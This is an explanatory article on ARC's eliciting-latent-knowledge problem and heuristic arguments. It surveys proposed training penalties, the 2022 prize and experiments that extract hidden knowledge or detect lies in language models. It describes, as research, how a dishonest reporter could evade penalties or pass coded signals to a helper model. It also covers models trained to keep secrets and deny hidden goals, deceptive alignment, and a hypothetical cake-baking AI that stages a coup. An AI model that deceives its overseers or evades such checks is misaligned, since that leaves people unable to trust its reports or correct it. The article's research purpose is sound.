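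AI assistants trained by amplification or debate might help people do science much faster, until people understood the transistors as well as the predictor does. Nobody had shown that such assistants would be safe or honest, but the report assumed they would be, to see whether the plan would then succeed. It argued that the plan could still fail, because gradient descent may learn some things far more efficiently than any process that people can follow. The report compared this to AlphaFold, DeepMind's network for predicting the shapes of proteins. A future version that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might be much more expensive to train than one that only predicted the shape.

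ARC wanted a method that added little to the resources needed for training. Within that limit, the predictor might use facts that people never learn, the gap Christiano had already found in amplification. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed people the developer had the resources to consult, and everyone would think its answers were right.

Imitative generalisation was supposed to close this gap by searching directly for the picture of the world that best predicts the data. The authors again assumed that it would work as intended, and again found a problem, because the best picture may not contain any diamonds. If it replaces the familiar objects with something else, a person who adopts it can forecast the footage very well and still not know whether the vault is empty.

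### Ontology identification

An ontology here is the set of things a model of the world is built from, such as atoms or pieces of furniture. Ontology identification is the problem of finding out how the contents of an AI's model correspond to the things people care about. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety non-profit, had studied this problem for years, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) credited them. The announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, described ARC's own contribution as a range of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem looks hard.

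ARC thought there was hope of solving the problem even if the predictor had a strange ontology. It asked readers to imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and hand us the program, along with a display on which we can watch ourselves. Science might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules, but finding the part that corresponds to a person could take only a few years, because the right match might be obvious once someone hit on it. To train a reporter, ARC needed to specify how people would recognise the right match for any predictor, since that specification could then serve as the reporter's loss.

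No one knew how often real networks would pose this problem. In the usual illustration, an AI thinks in terms of atoms and people think in terms of solid objects, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" called such a clean mismatch unlikely. It also described an AI that predicts how society will behave from principles that never mention what any individual wants. Its main concern was messier cases, such as large language models. Researchers who look inside one recognise some of the structure but fail to recognise much more of it, and some of the model's behaviour may have no short explanation. The report also called it plausible that AI systems would mostly use human concepts.

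ARC was unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. The other hard cases were models that run their own learning or planning while making a single forecast. For instance, a predictor might train a small special-purpose model of the objects in the vault. That model could have its own latent knowledge, and getting the reporter to reveal it would require solving the whole problem again.

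The issue still comes up in proposals for honest AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) treats latent knowledge as a challenge to its own scheme, which expresses statements of fact in a different form from reports of what somebody said. A user can therefore ask about the fact itself instead of getting a prediction of what a human would say. The system also describes visible and hidden things in the same language, which is supposed to let it answer questions about hidden things that it never encountered in training. This directly addresses the human simulator, but only for beliefs that the system can put into words, and ARC's hardest cases involve beliefs that it can't.

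### Penalties for the wrong reporter

No set of training examples seemed certain to separate the reporters, so ARC looked for differences in how they work. A developer can add a penalty to the loss, such as one for complexity, and training will then favor the reporter with the smaller penalty.

Penalizing complexity may not favor the direct translator over the human simulator when the predictor is very detailed. The human simulator has to contain a complete model of how people reason about the world, whereas the direct translator only needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, and the definitions get longer as the predictor becomes more detailed. Counting the people in a room is easy in a model made of solid objects, harder in one made of molecules, and harder still in one made of atoms or fields.

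"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" checks this in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead, where simple rules set each cell's next state from its neighbours. The predictor tracks every cell. The imaginary people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and from these totals they have learned to recognise objects, including one that always travels diagonally. The direct translator has to store each object's exact pattern of cells, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The human simulator only has to store how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the penalty favours the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

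A penalty on computing time runs into similar trouble. The human simulator has to carry out a long chain of human inference to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor has ten trillion nodes, the lookup may itself be slow. The direct translator would still have the advantage if the human inference were hard enough. Some inferences certainly are, such as recovering an encrypted message from the scrambled text alone, but neither reporter could solve a puzzle like that. ARC needed training questions that are very hard for someone who saw only the footage and easy for someone who knows what happened. It had no method for producing them, though it thought this approach was far more promising than the earlier ones.

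The report then considers the order in which the predictor works things out, with the footage computed last. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, but the human simulator has to wait for the footage in case it contains a clue. For example, a fake screen that the thief put in front of the camera might tear an hour later. A developer could therefore penalise the reporter for each step of the predictor's calculation it waits for before answering.

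The counterexample is a careful thief who first tampers with the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody will ever be able to tell. Once the tampering has succeeded, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. This reporter will often finish before the direct translator does, so the penalty favours it. But it gives the wrong answer when the diamond is stolen and nobody can tell, which is the situation the reporter was built to catch.

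The direct translator also depends more on the details of its predictor. It might detect the diamond by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, and its answers would become gibberish if someone rearranged the predictor. The human simulator needs only the actions and the footage, so it works with almost any predictor, and a developer could penalise it for that. But a human simulator can avoid this penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. It has more to memorise if the predictor is complicated, but a predictor can be enormous and still be simple to describe, as a simulation of physics is when every atom obeys the same few laws.

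The most elaborate penalty is based on suspicious patterns across many cases. Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops them, and a plan includes repeatedly reading one memory location, which looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera. Given such a plan, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault stopping the thief, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. People don't know why the memory location matters, and would put both chances at 1%.

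The human simulator takes its footage from the predictor, so it sees a safe-looking diamond in half of the cases. A person would consider it equally likely that the vault worked or that someone tampered with the camera, so the simulator attributes about half of these cases to each. It therefore reports tampering 25% of the time and a successful defence 25% of the time, but almost never both together. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in about 6% of cases (25% × 25%). The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, with both happening about 0.5% of the time, as expected for unrelated events. When a reporter's answers make the two events this close to mutually exclusive, the developer has reason to suspect a human simulator and can penalise it.

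Complexity theorists have found that a questioner can verify far more by examining two witnesses who cannot confer than by examining one, because the witnesses' lies have to be consistent with each other. ARC hoped for a similar effect here. If a reporter has no information about which other cases its answers will be compared with, answering honestly might be the easiest way to stay consistent.

A dishonest reporter would now have to work out which patterns the developer will check and adjust its answers to suit. To do this, it would need to find out where people's expectations are wrong. Running the predictor many times would be very slow, but the reporter could use a smaller model instead. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model, a model only twice the size of the human one might reveal enough of the errors with almost no extra computation. The authors admitted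 that this argument was "very far from watertight", and they did not show that every possible consistency check would fail.

The approach ARC liked best, though one of the vaguest, was to choose between reporters by looking at why their answers are consistent. People expect that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will usually still be there after eleven, and both reporters' answers would fit this expectation. The direct translator's answers fit because the predictor contains the pattern, perhaps as one neuron for the diamond at minute ten with a strong connection to another for minute eleven. The human simulator's answers fit because it searches for answers that people will find consistent. A developer who could trace these reasons could choose the reporter whose consistency comes from the predictor. But ARC could not yet say what a reason is, and most of its work since then has been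 an attempt to answer that question.

They also described what they would do if someone handed them a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train many reporters, using different data and different combinations of penalties, and reject any plan if even one reporter said there was tampering. A human simulator fails by reporting that all is well, so it makes sense to believe a single report of tampering. They thought this might work on fairly simple cases of the problem, but would almost certainly fail for large models that learn or plan internally.

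### What a worst-case solution would buy

Each of these failures depends on a pessimistic assumption about the predictor, and ARC knew that these assumptions might be false. Training on easy questions might be enough to produce honest answers to hard ones. Or people might be able to use weaker AI systems, whose work they can check, to solve the rest of the problem. ARC thought either could happen but did not want to rely on them. A method that works only while AI systems can't outsmart people could fail soon after they can, and if progress is fast there may be no time to find another. Even without a full solution, a list of the ways the best methods fail would help experimenters know what to look for.

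ARC also believed that a solution would solve much of the rest of alignment. To explain why, ARC imagined that the most efficient way to train a very intelligent AI is to reward it for baking delicious cakes. Once the AI is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to give its cakes 10 out of 10 forever. ARC hoped to acquire the same knowledge without training such an agent. Imitative generalisation and amplification would find whatever knowledge is most useful for baking, and a solution to the latent knowledge problem would connect it to things that people understand, such as whether anyone is alive. People could use both to score possible futures, and the developer would train a new AI on their scores. ARC had looked for weak points elsewhere in this plan and concluded that extracting the knowledge was much of the difficulty.

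*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests that questions as plain as "is the diamond there?" could help people judge the distant future if they delegate that judgment to their future selves. People today only have to decide which possible version of themselves tomorrow they would trust, and for that they need to know such things as whether that person has eaten, is unhurt and hasn't been replaced by a lookalike. Tomorrow's person chooses a successor in the same way, and the large questions are left to people who have had much longer to think.

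This could go wrong if something changes people too subtly for anyone to notice. In one example from the report, a brilliant marketer designs a ten-second advert that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests comparing many futures that look equally good from today. If the viewer wants paperclips only in the future where they saw that advert, their enthusiasm should not count for much. The report presents this as a best guess that needs a lot more work. The comparison also requires the AI to answer questions about things that never happened, which may be harder than reporting what it expects.

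A good training score does not rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to get through training. The authors believed that techniques that solved the latent knowledge problem would probably apply directly to this problem too. Both the deceptive model and the human simulator are dishonest systems that do exactly as well in training as an honest one, so a penalty that reliably selects the direct translator over the human simulator might also select an honest model over a deceptive one.

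### The forecast for 2022

The authors were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding why it was so difficult. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. He gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year, enough to change the whole picture.

According to its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had turned almost entirely to the search for reasons by November 2022, though it thought there was a good chance that no method could find them. The hope was only weakly fulfilled, since ARC had chosen a direction but had neither a solution nor a clear account of why the problem was hard. In October 2024, ARC said it no longer pursued most of the report's other approaches.

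## 2022: the prize, and what others did with the problem

In January 2022, a few weeks after publishing its report, ARC offered the public money for training methods that might produce the direct translator instead of the human simulator. It received 197 proposals, none of which solved the problem. Other researchers have since extracted a good deal of hidden knowledge from real language models, though under easier conditions than ARC's.

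### The rules and the winners

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* sets out the rules for its contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). An entry earned $5,000 if it dealt with every counterexample published so far, even if a new counterexample then defeated it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC could also publish a popular idea with a counterexample, which later entries then had to handle.

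The difficulties described in the report all applied at once. ARC suspected that better training data could not overcome them, and mainly wanted methods that used the model's internals.

Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest* that the contest existed mostly to find researchers for ARC, which then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people sent in 30 proposals by mid-January and that eight people received a total of $70,000. Sam Marks won the largest award, $20,000. Jacob Hilton, who later ran ARC, won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. Karnofsky also entered, and would have won $15,000 if board members had been eligible.

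The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but most explored approaches it had already considered. It also admitted that its judging had been slightly inconsistent.

### How the winning ideas failed

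The most popular winning idea was to reward the reporter for being useful to another AI. In the usual version, a helper model reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's internal state. The direct translator's answers should help a lot because they describe what the predictor has worked out, while the human simulator's answers reveal little beyond what the footage already shows.

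ARC objected that a reporter can pass on information in code. Training might produce a reporter whose choice of words tells the helper about the predictor's state, even though its answers are false. Some entrants tried to prevent this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other. ARC then imagined a code that uses details no observation can settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A developer can leave out irrelevant questions like that one, but if people can't rule out tampering, many relevant details are unsettled too, including whether tampering took place. The reporter's answer to that question might then depend on what it signals to the helper rather than on whether it is true.

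Marks suggested that an honest reporter's answers should change smoothly. Suppose a robber puts a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened. The human simulator reports a missing diamond nine times and then a safe one. A developer could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

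The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the stored text but can greatly change the world it describes, so the direct translator's answers would also change a lot. Requiring the predictor to use a smoother representation doesn't obviously help, because a slight change in a ball's momentum can greatly change where it is a few seconds later.

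Other entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter saw it. The compressed version would have to contain enough to answer many questions but too little to reconstruct the footage, which the human simulator needs. ARC replied that the compressor could itself compute what a person would believe after watching the footage, and store only that. This would take up even less space than an accurate summary of the predictor's state, because it would leave out everything that people can't understand. ARC was not sure that any computer could do this with little enough computation. It expected that in practice the best compressor would translate the predictor's state accurately in some places and simulate human beliefs in others.

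Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, among others, suggested training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. Honest translation may well be the simplest policy when the predictor is simple. If each new predictor differs only slightly from the last, a small adjustment should keep the reporter honest, whereas switching to human simulation would take a larger one. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for much the same reason. However, a predictor might start to use a new way of modelling the world, at first for only a small part of its forecast. Translating the new model honestly would require a large addition to the reporter all at once. It could be simpler to add a human simulator for that part, and the reporter would become less honest as the predictor used the new model for more of its forecast.

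Some entries that ARC discussed separately proposed training on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that the model would extrapolate to the truth. ARC objected that the model might only learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat more careful than any in its training data, who could still miss some kinds of tampering. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It tells the model during training how good the oversight is, then tries to draw on the model's idea of a perfect evaluator in deployment. ARC's objection would apply here too.

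### What people made of it

Karnofsky warned that most entrants would spend over half their time trying to understand the rules. He still recommended the contest to people who would never work at ARC, because seeing this kind of research up close would help them judge how hard alignment is, much as visiting a charity helps a donor. His own basic questions had led the authors to fill gaps in the report. One early prize winner, who had been on the forum LessWrong for about a month, commented under *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the award was an incentive to try harder. Another entrant recalled weekend retreats devoted to the problem and said the builder-breaker method was the most valuable thing to come out of it.

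The same entrant was not persuaded by the focus on the worst case and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they lowered the chance of disaster. Another reader thought that the most promising solutions would rely on some structure that real networks share, and that ARC's standard ruled them out.

ARC had acknowledged in the contest rules that the failures it described "may or may not come up in practice". Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) quotes Xu's view from that April. After about nine months of work, ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick but found no fundamental obstacle. Xu put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three, and thought ARC was unlikely to relax the problem unless it found a basic reason why the strict version was impossible. This explains why ARC persisted, but it doesn't answer the objection, because experiments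 are needed to find out whether real networks share a usable structure.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the opposite complaint, that ARC's assumptions were too mild. He argued that an AI system might suddenly become much more capable through something other than gradient descent, just as human technology advanced through culture after our genes had more or less stopped changing. The reporter might then be unable to interpret the system's new concepts. If the reporter suddenly became more capable too, developers would need a way to keep it honest through the change, which was the original problem.

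### Looking for truth inside language models

Burns, Ye and colleagues reported the best-known early experiment in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (December 2022). They tried to find out what a model believed without using any correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The researchers turned each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into one text that answers yes and another that answers no. They ran the model on both and recorded its activations, the numbers inside the network as it reads. They then subtracted the average activations for all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and did the same for the "no" texts, so that the method would not simply detect which word came last. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations, gave each text a probability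 of being true. Calling these probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the researchers trained the probe to minimise

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second prevents the probe from always answering 0.5. A probe that answers 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that answers 0.5 both times has a loss of 0.25.

They tested six models on ten sets of questions. One model had already trained on most of the data. Across the other five, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Probes trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had a large effect on only one model, whose own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed high, at 83.8%.

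The probe could separate the statements into two groups but could not identify which group was true, so the researchers tried both labellings and counted the better score. A more serious problem is that negating a statement reverses whether a typical person believes it as well as whether it is true, so the method has no built-in preference for the direct translator over the human simulator. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent feature left after the subtraction may not be knowledge.

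In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test closer to ARC's. They trained 96 models, covering 12 kinds of question, to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. For sums, for example, Bob accepts an answer whose first digit is one too high. The researchers trained probes only on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's to see whether the probes' outputs would match the truth or the model's answers.

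The probes mostly tracked the truth, especially in the middle layers of the network. The best kind of probe scored 89% on a scale where 0% means separating true from false as well as Bob's answers do and 100% means separating them as well as Alice's do. It still scored 75% when trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. Contrast-consistent search scored 54% on that harder test, so correct labels on easy questions were more useful than logical consistency alone.

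### Secrets, censorship and lies

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three models to keep secrets. The first gives hints about a secret word but never says it, the second follows an encoded instruction, and the third acts on knowledge of the user's gender while denying that it has any. An auditor model then tried to guess each secret. Reading the models' activations helped, but the best methods needed only text, such as starting the model's reply with "My secret is:" and letting it finish the sentence.

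A few months later, *Activation Oracles* (2025) described a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations, a design much closer to ARC's reporter. The oracle beat all the other methods that look inside the model on these secret-keeping tests, and did at least as well as the best text-only methods on two of the three. But an oracle might also answer by reconstructing the text around the activations, without reading what the model knows, a failure rather like human simulation. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) avoided this in its test by using text that never contained the secret. It describes the case where an auditor doesn't know what to look for as the hardest and most important. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training on activations from secret-keeping models can leave an oracle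 unable to detect the concept it is supposed to reveal.

Information may be unusually easy to extract from models that researchers have trained to hide it. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) therefore used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They asked 90 questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. Over ten attempts at each question, one model's answers included 26% of the facts. After the model was trained on honest answers about unrelated subjects, they included 73%. The training data contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. Some of the successful methods may have worked only by weakening the censorship, since training on ordinary conversations also helped. No method removed every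 falsehood.

The most impressive result so far is from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026). It trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. In nearly all of that half, a reader could spot the falsehood from the conversation or from common knowledge. The paper then tested probes on two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one had been trained to pursue that goal, so the same denial was a lie from one and true from the other. With any written reasoning removed, the best probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in this setting.

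Nobody could have done this by reading the text, so the probe cannot have been predicting what a reader would believe. This is good evidence that training on cases people can judge sometimes produces honest answers about cases they can't, as ARC had hoped in 2021.

### Why this falls short of what ARC asked for

All these studies measure how often a method works on particular models and questions. ARC wanted a method that would work no matter how training had shaped the model, so even a perfect score on every existing model would not have met its standard.

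The experiments also need questions with known answers because, as Mallen and colleagues point out, researchers could not score a method on questions that defeat human experts. The hidden facts are therefore things like sums, secret words and historical events, which people already have words for. ARC's hardest cases involve a model that predicts the world using concepts people lack. In some of these cases, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be. Friedl and colleagues note this problem for questions about something with no counterpart in the AI's picture of the world.

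ARC also wanted to use the reporter's answers to choose plans. A monitor that catches 94% of lies is very useful if lies are rare and occur roughly at random. But the SmartVault's planner searches through a huge number of plans for one that looks good. If the reporter approves even a few in which the diamond is gone, the search may well find them.

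## November 2022: estimates by argument instead of proof

ARC wanted to choose between reporters by the reasons for their answers, but it had no definition of a reason. A short mathematical proof comes close to being a reason, since it often shows why a statement is true. But ARC did not expect anyone to prove much about a large neural network, so it looked for a kind of argument that explains the way a proof does but doesn't give certainty.

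In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) use the term "heuristic argument" for one that proceeds step by step from definitions, like a proof, but ends in a best estimate that a later argument can overturn. Mathematicians constantly use such arguments but have no agreed rules for them. The paper mostly sets out the problem of finding those rules and does not solve it.

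The arguments rest on one default guess:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

Here E means the average value. The equation holds exactly when X and Y are uncorrelated, and the presumption of independence is the rule of using it unless someone has given a reason to think X and Y are related. For events, this means multiplying the probabilities. If it rains on 30% of days and a café closes on 10% of days, the default guess is that both happen on 3% of days. If someone then points out that the café is on a beach and closes when it rains, the guess has to change. The paper credits the mathematician Terence Tao, who described the rule in much the same form in 2012.

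### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 41 and 43. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. Mathematicians have made progress towards a proof by showing that infinitely many primes are followed by another prime within some fixed distance, which would have to be 2 to prove the conjecture. The first such proof gave a distance of 70 million, and later work lowered it to 600, 246 and 240, according to *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* (Song and Yue, September 2026), which lowers it to 236. In the same month, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra reached 182 in *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026).

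Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, and estimating how many there are takes only a few lines. By the prime number theorem, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same is true of the number two above it. If the two events are independent, both numbers are prime with probability 1/ln² N, which gives about N/ln² N pairs up to N. Around 10,000 the logarithm is 9.2, so roughly one number in 85 should begin a pair, or about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The estimate N/ln² N grows without limit as N does, and applying the presumption of independence again gives the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many such pairs, a probability of 1.

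The events are slightly related. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Since x is not a multiple of 3, x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half of the time instead of a third of the time, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and the factors get closer to 1 as the primes get larger. Together, all these factors raise the estimate by about 32%.

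G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood derived the corrected formula about a century ago, using a method that the American Mathematical Society's *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?* describes as not at all rigorous but very convincing. When the density 1/ln x is calculated separately for each number x, the formula predicts 8,248 pairs below a million, close to the actual count of 8,169.

### Two ways to be wrong

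There are four pairs of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, beginning at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. The corrected estimate is about 1.6. If pairs turned up at random at that rate, a stretch of this length would contain four or more about 7% of the time. The difference is due to chance, which the estimate allows for, so it needs no further explanation.

The other kind of error is much worse. Suppose we want to know how many pairs x and x + 1 are both prime. The same reasoning gives N/ln² N pairs, and infinitely many of them with probability 1. Then we notice that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 was wrong because it accounted only for chance and left out the possibility that a new argument would overturn the estimate. Christiano and his co-authors call this second kind of uncertainty defeasibility.

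Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is more than 2, shows both kinds of revision. For n = 4, a simple heuristic argument gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking by hand that no solution has a = 6 and b ≤ 6 lowers this to 2.3%. Any solution can be scaled up to make others, so counting only the unscaled ones lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Fourth powers are also unevenly spread, which raises it to 1.7%, and they leave only certain remainders when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%. After a modest number of further checks, the estimated chance that there are no solutions is 99.99%.

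For n = 3 the simple argument fails badly. It predicts infinitely many solutions with probability 1, but only about three among numbers up to a million. A search up to a million finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. But a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and a careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability that any exist drops from 1 to 0.

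Failures this dramatic seem to be rare. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, but the simple argument predicts infinitely many, spread sparsely. Noam Elkies found a counterexample in 1988. The smallest is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

### From proof verifier to heuristic estimator

A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns "true", "false" or no verdict. Without a valid proof it gives no verdict, however obvious the answer looks. Christiano and colleagues wanted an equivalent program for heuristic arguments, called a heuristic estimator. It would take a formally defined quantity and a set of heuristic arguments, and would always return a number, giving a default estimate if there were no arguments.

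A verifier needs only one valid proof, but the estimator takes a set of arguments because no single argument settles whether a statement is true. If Alice finds a reason to think the statement is true and Bob finds a reason to think it is false, the estimator has to weigh both.

Random sampling technically fits this definition, but Christiano and colleagues wanted deductive estimators, which work forwards from a program's definition to its behaviour. If a program returns 1 on each of a thousand random inputs, that is better evidence that it nearly always returns 1 than any heuristic argument could give, but it doesn't show why. Sampling could give the same evidence about a program too scrambled for anyone to follow. They admitted that they couldn't precisely define the difference between deductive estimation and sampling. Requiring an estimator to avoid randomness is not enough, since it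 could test the program on a fixed list of random-looking inputs and learn no more than it would from random ones.

Earlier work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements was mostly about learning from experience. Logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when given the argument above. It would start relying on such arguments only after they had led to good predictions many times.

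### Six properties

The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have. Below, Ẽ(X) is the estimate of X from whatever arguments are available.

- Constants: the estimate of a known number is that number, so Ẽ(7) = 7.
- Linearity: Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y), where a and b are constants.
- Respect for proofs: if someone can prove that X is at least 0, there is a corresponding heuristic argument that keeps Ẽ(X) at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
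- Indifference to irrelevant arguments: an argument that has no bearing on X leaves Ẽ(X) unchanged.
- Indifference to repetition and order: giving the same arguments twice, or in a different order, makes no difference.
- Presumption of independence: if no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X) × Ẽ(Y).

Two of these are informal, because the paper has no exact definition of an irrelevant argument or of a reason to think that two quantities are related.

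To show what the list rules out, the paper describes a deliberately bad estimator. It accepts only proofs that X lies between two bounds, and it answers with the midpoint of the tightest bounds. Now let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. There are four cases, and each of these products is 1 in one case and 0 in the others:

AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B, (1 − A)(1 − B)

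The only provable fact about each product is that it is 0 or 1, so the bad estimator gives 1/2 for all four. These estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the four cases must hold, so the products provably add up to 1, and the estimator gives 1 for their sum. This violates linearity. A sensible estimator would treat A and B as unrelated coin tosses and give each product 1/4.

It is easy to satisfy some of the properties and hard to satisfy them all. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and an average square of 1. Someone has shown that XY and YZ both average 0.9, and nobody has said anything about X and Z, so the presumption of independence gives XZ an average of 0. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

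1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2

but a square can't be negative, and the proof of that is trivial. The default guess has contradicted a proof. In this case there is a good repair. X and Z are both closely related to Y, so a better guess for XZ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which brings the answer up to 0.42. When many quantities are related at once, the authors knew of no repair that didn't take exponentially longer. Their own best candidate, an algorithm called cumulant propagation, has all the properties except respect for proofs.

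One critic argues in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* that the difficulty is fundamental. ARC promised a single language for statistical guesses and chains of logic, but the critic says that the two are entirely separate and that examples like the twin primes do nothing to join them. The −1.2 is some support for this, since it arises exactly where a statistical guess is combined with a proof, but it isn't conclusive, because the repair reconciles the two in the simple case.

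ARC has since changed its requirements for a heuristic estimator. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) add the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

### Why more arguments can make an estimate worse

Unlike a valid proof, a valid heuristic argument can lead further from the truth. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with no reason to expect one value over the other. The estimate of A + B + C is 0. Someone then proves that A = 1, and the estimate rises to 1. If B and C both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the estimate was off by 1 before the proof and is off by 2 after it, even though nobody made a mistake.

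Someone who chooses arguments to mislead can make the error as large as they like by revealing only the terms of a long sum that push the estimate away from the true total. Letting an opponent reply doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a sum has 300 terms, of which 100 are 2 and 200 are −1, so the total is 0. Each argument reveals one term, and the estimator counts unrevealed terms as 0. One debater wants a high estimate and reveals only 2s, and the other reveals only −1s. After a hundred turns each, the estimate is 100. The second debater could bring it back to 0 by revealing the remaining terms, but the paper gives an infinite sum for which the estimate goes to infinity although the true total is finite.

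The estimator goes wrong here because it ignores how the arguments were chosen. A person who knew that one debater was picking 2s would discount them. "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" leaves out such reasoning and argues that an estimate is still reasonable when nobody has selected the arguments to mislead. The paper reports finding these failures only for quantities it calls "poorly behaved". It says its goal would be impossible if a subtler version of the problem affected every quantity.

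### The open problem

The main open problem is to find an estimator Ẽ that accepts sound heuristic arguments but not spurious ones. More precisely, for any informal argument that a quantity X is about μ, there should be a formal version, π, such that Ẽ estimates X as roughly μ whenever π is among the arguments it receives, even if all the others were chosen to mislead it.

ARC had no definition of a spurious argument, so it suggested testing estimators on cases where any large change to μ would astonish experts. One case is the twin prime estimate, and another concerns SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. If its output bits behave like unrelated coin tosses, the chance that some 256-bit input produces all zeros is about 63%. A valid argument that changed this estimate substantially would be a major event in cryptography, so an argument that shifts the estimator's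 output that far is probably spurious. Anyone could pass a fixed list of such tests by building in the answers, so ARC planned to keep a large private set of examples for testing proposals.

Many obvious designs accept too many arguments. Number theorists often use Harald Cramér's 1936 model, which treats each number x as prime with independent probability 1/ln x. This misses facts such as every prime above 2 being odd. A natural improvement would let an argument prove any fact about the primes, then treat the primes as a random set for which that fact holds. But someone who chooses which facts to include can reach any conclusion. Mathematicians avoid this by judging when the model applies, and nobody has turned that judgement into a program.

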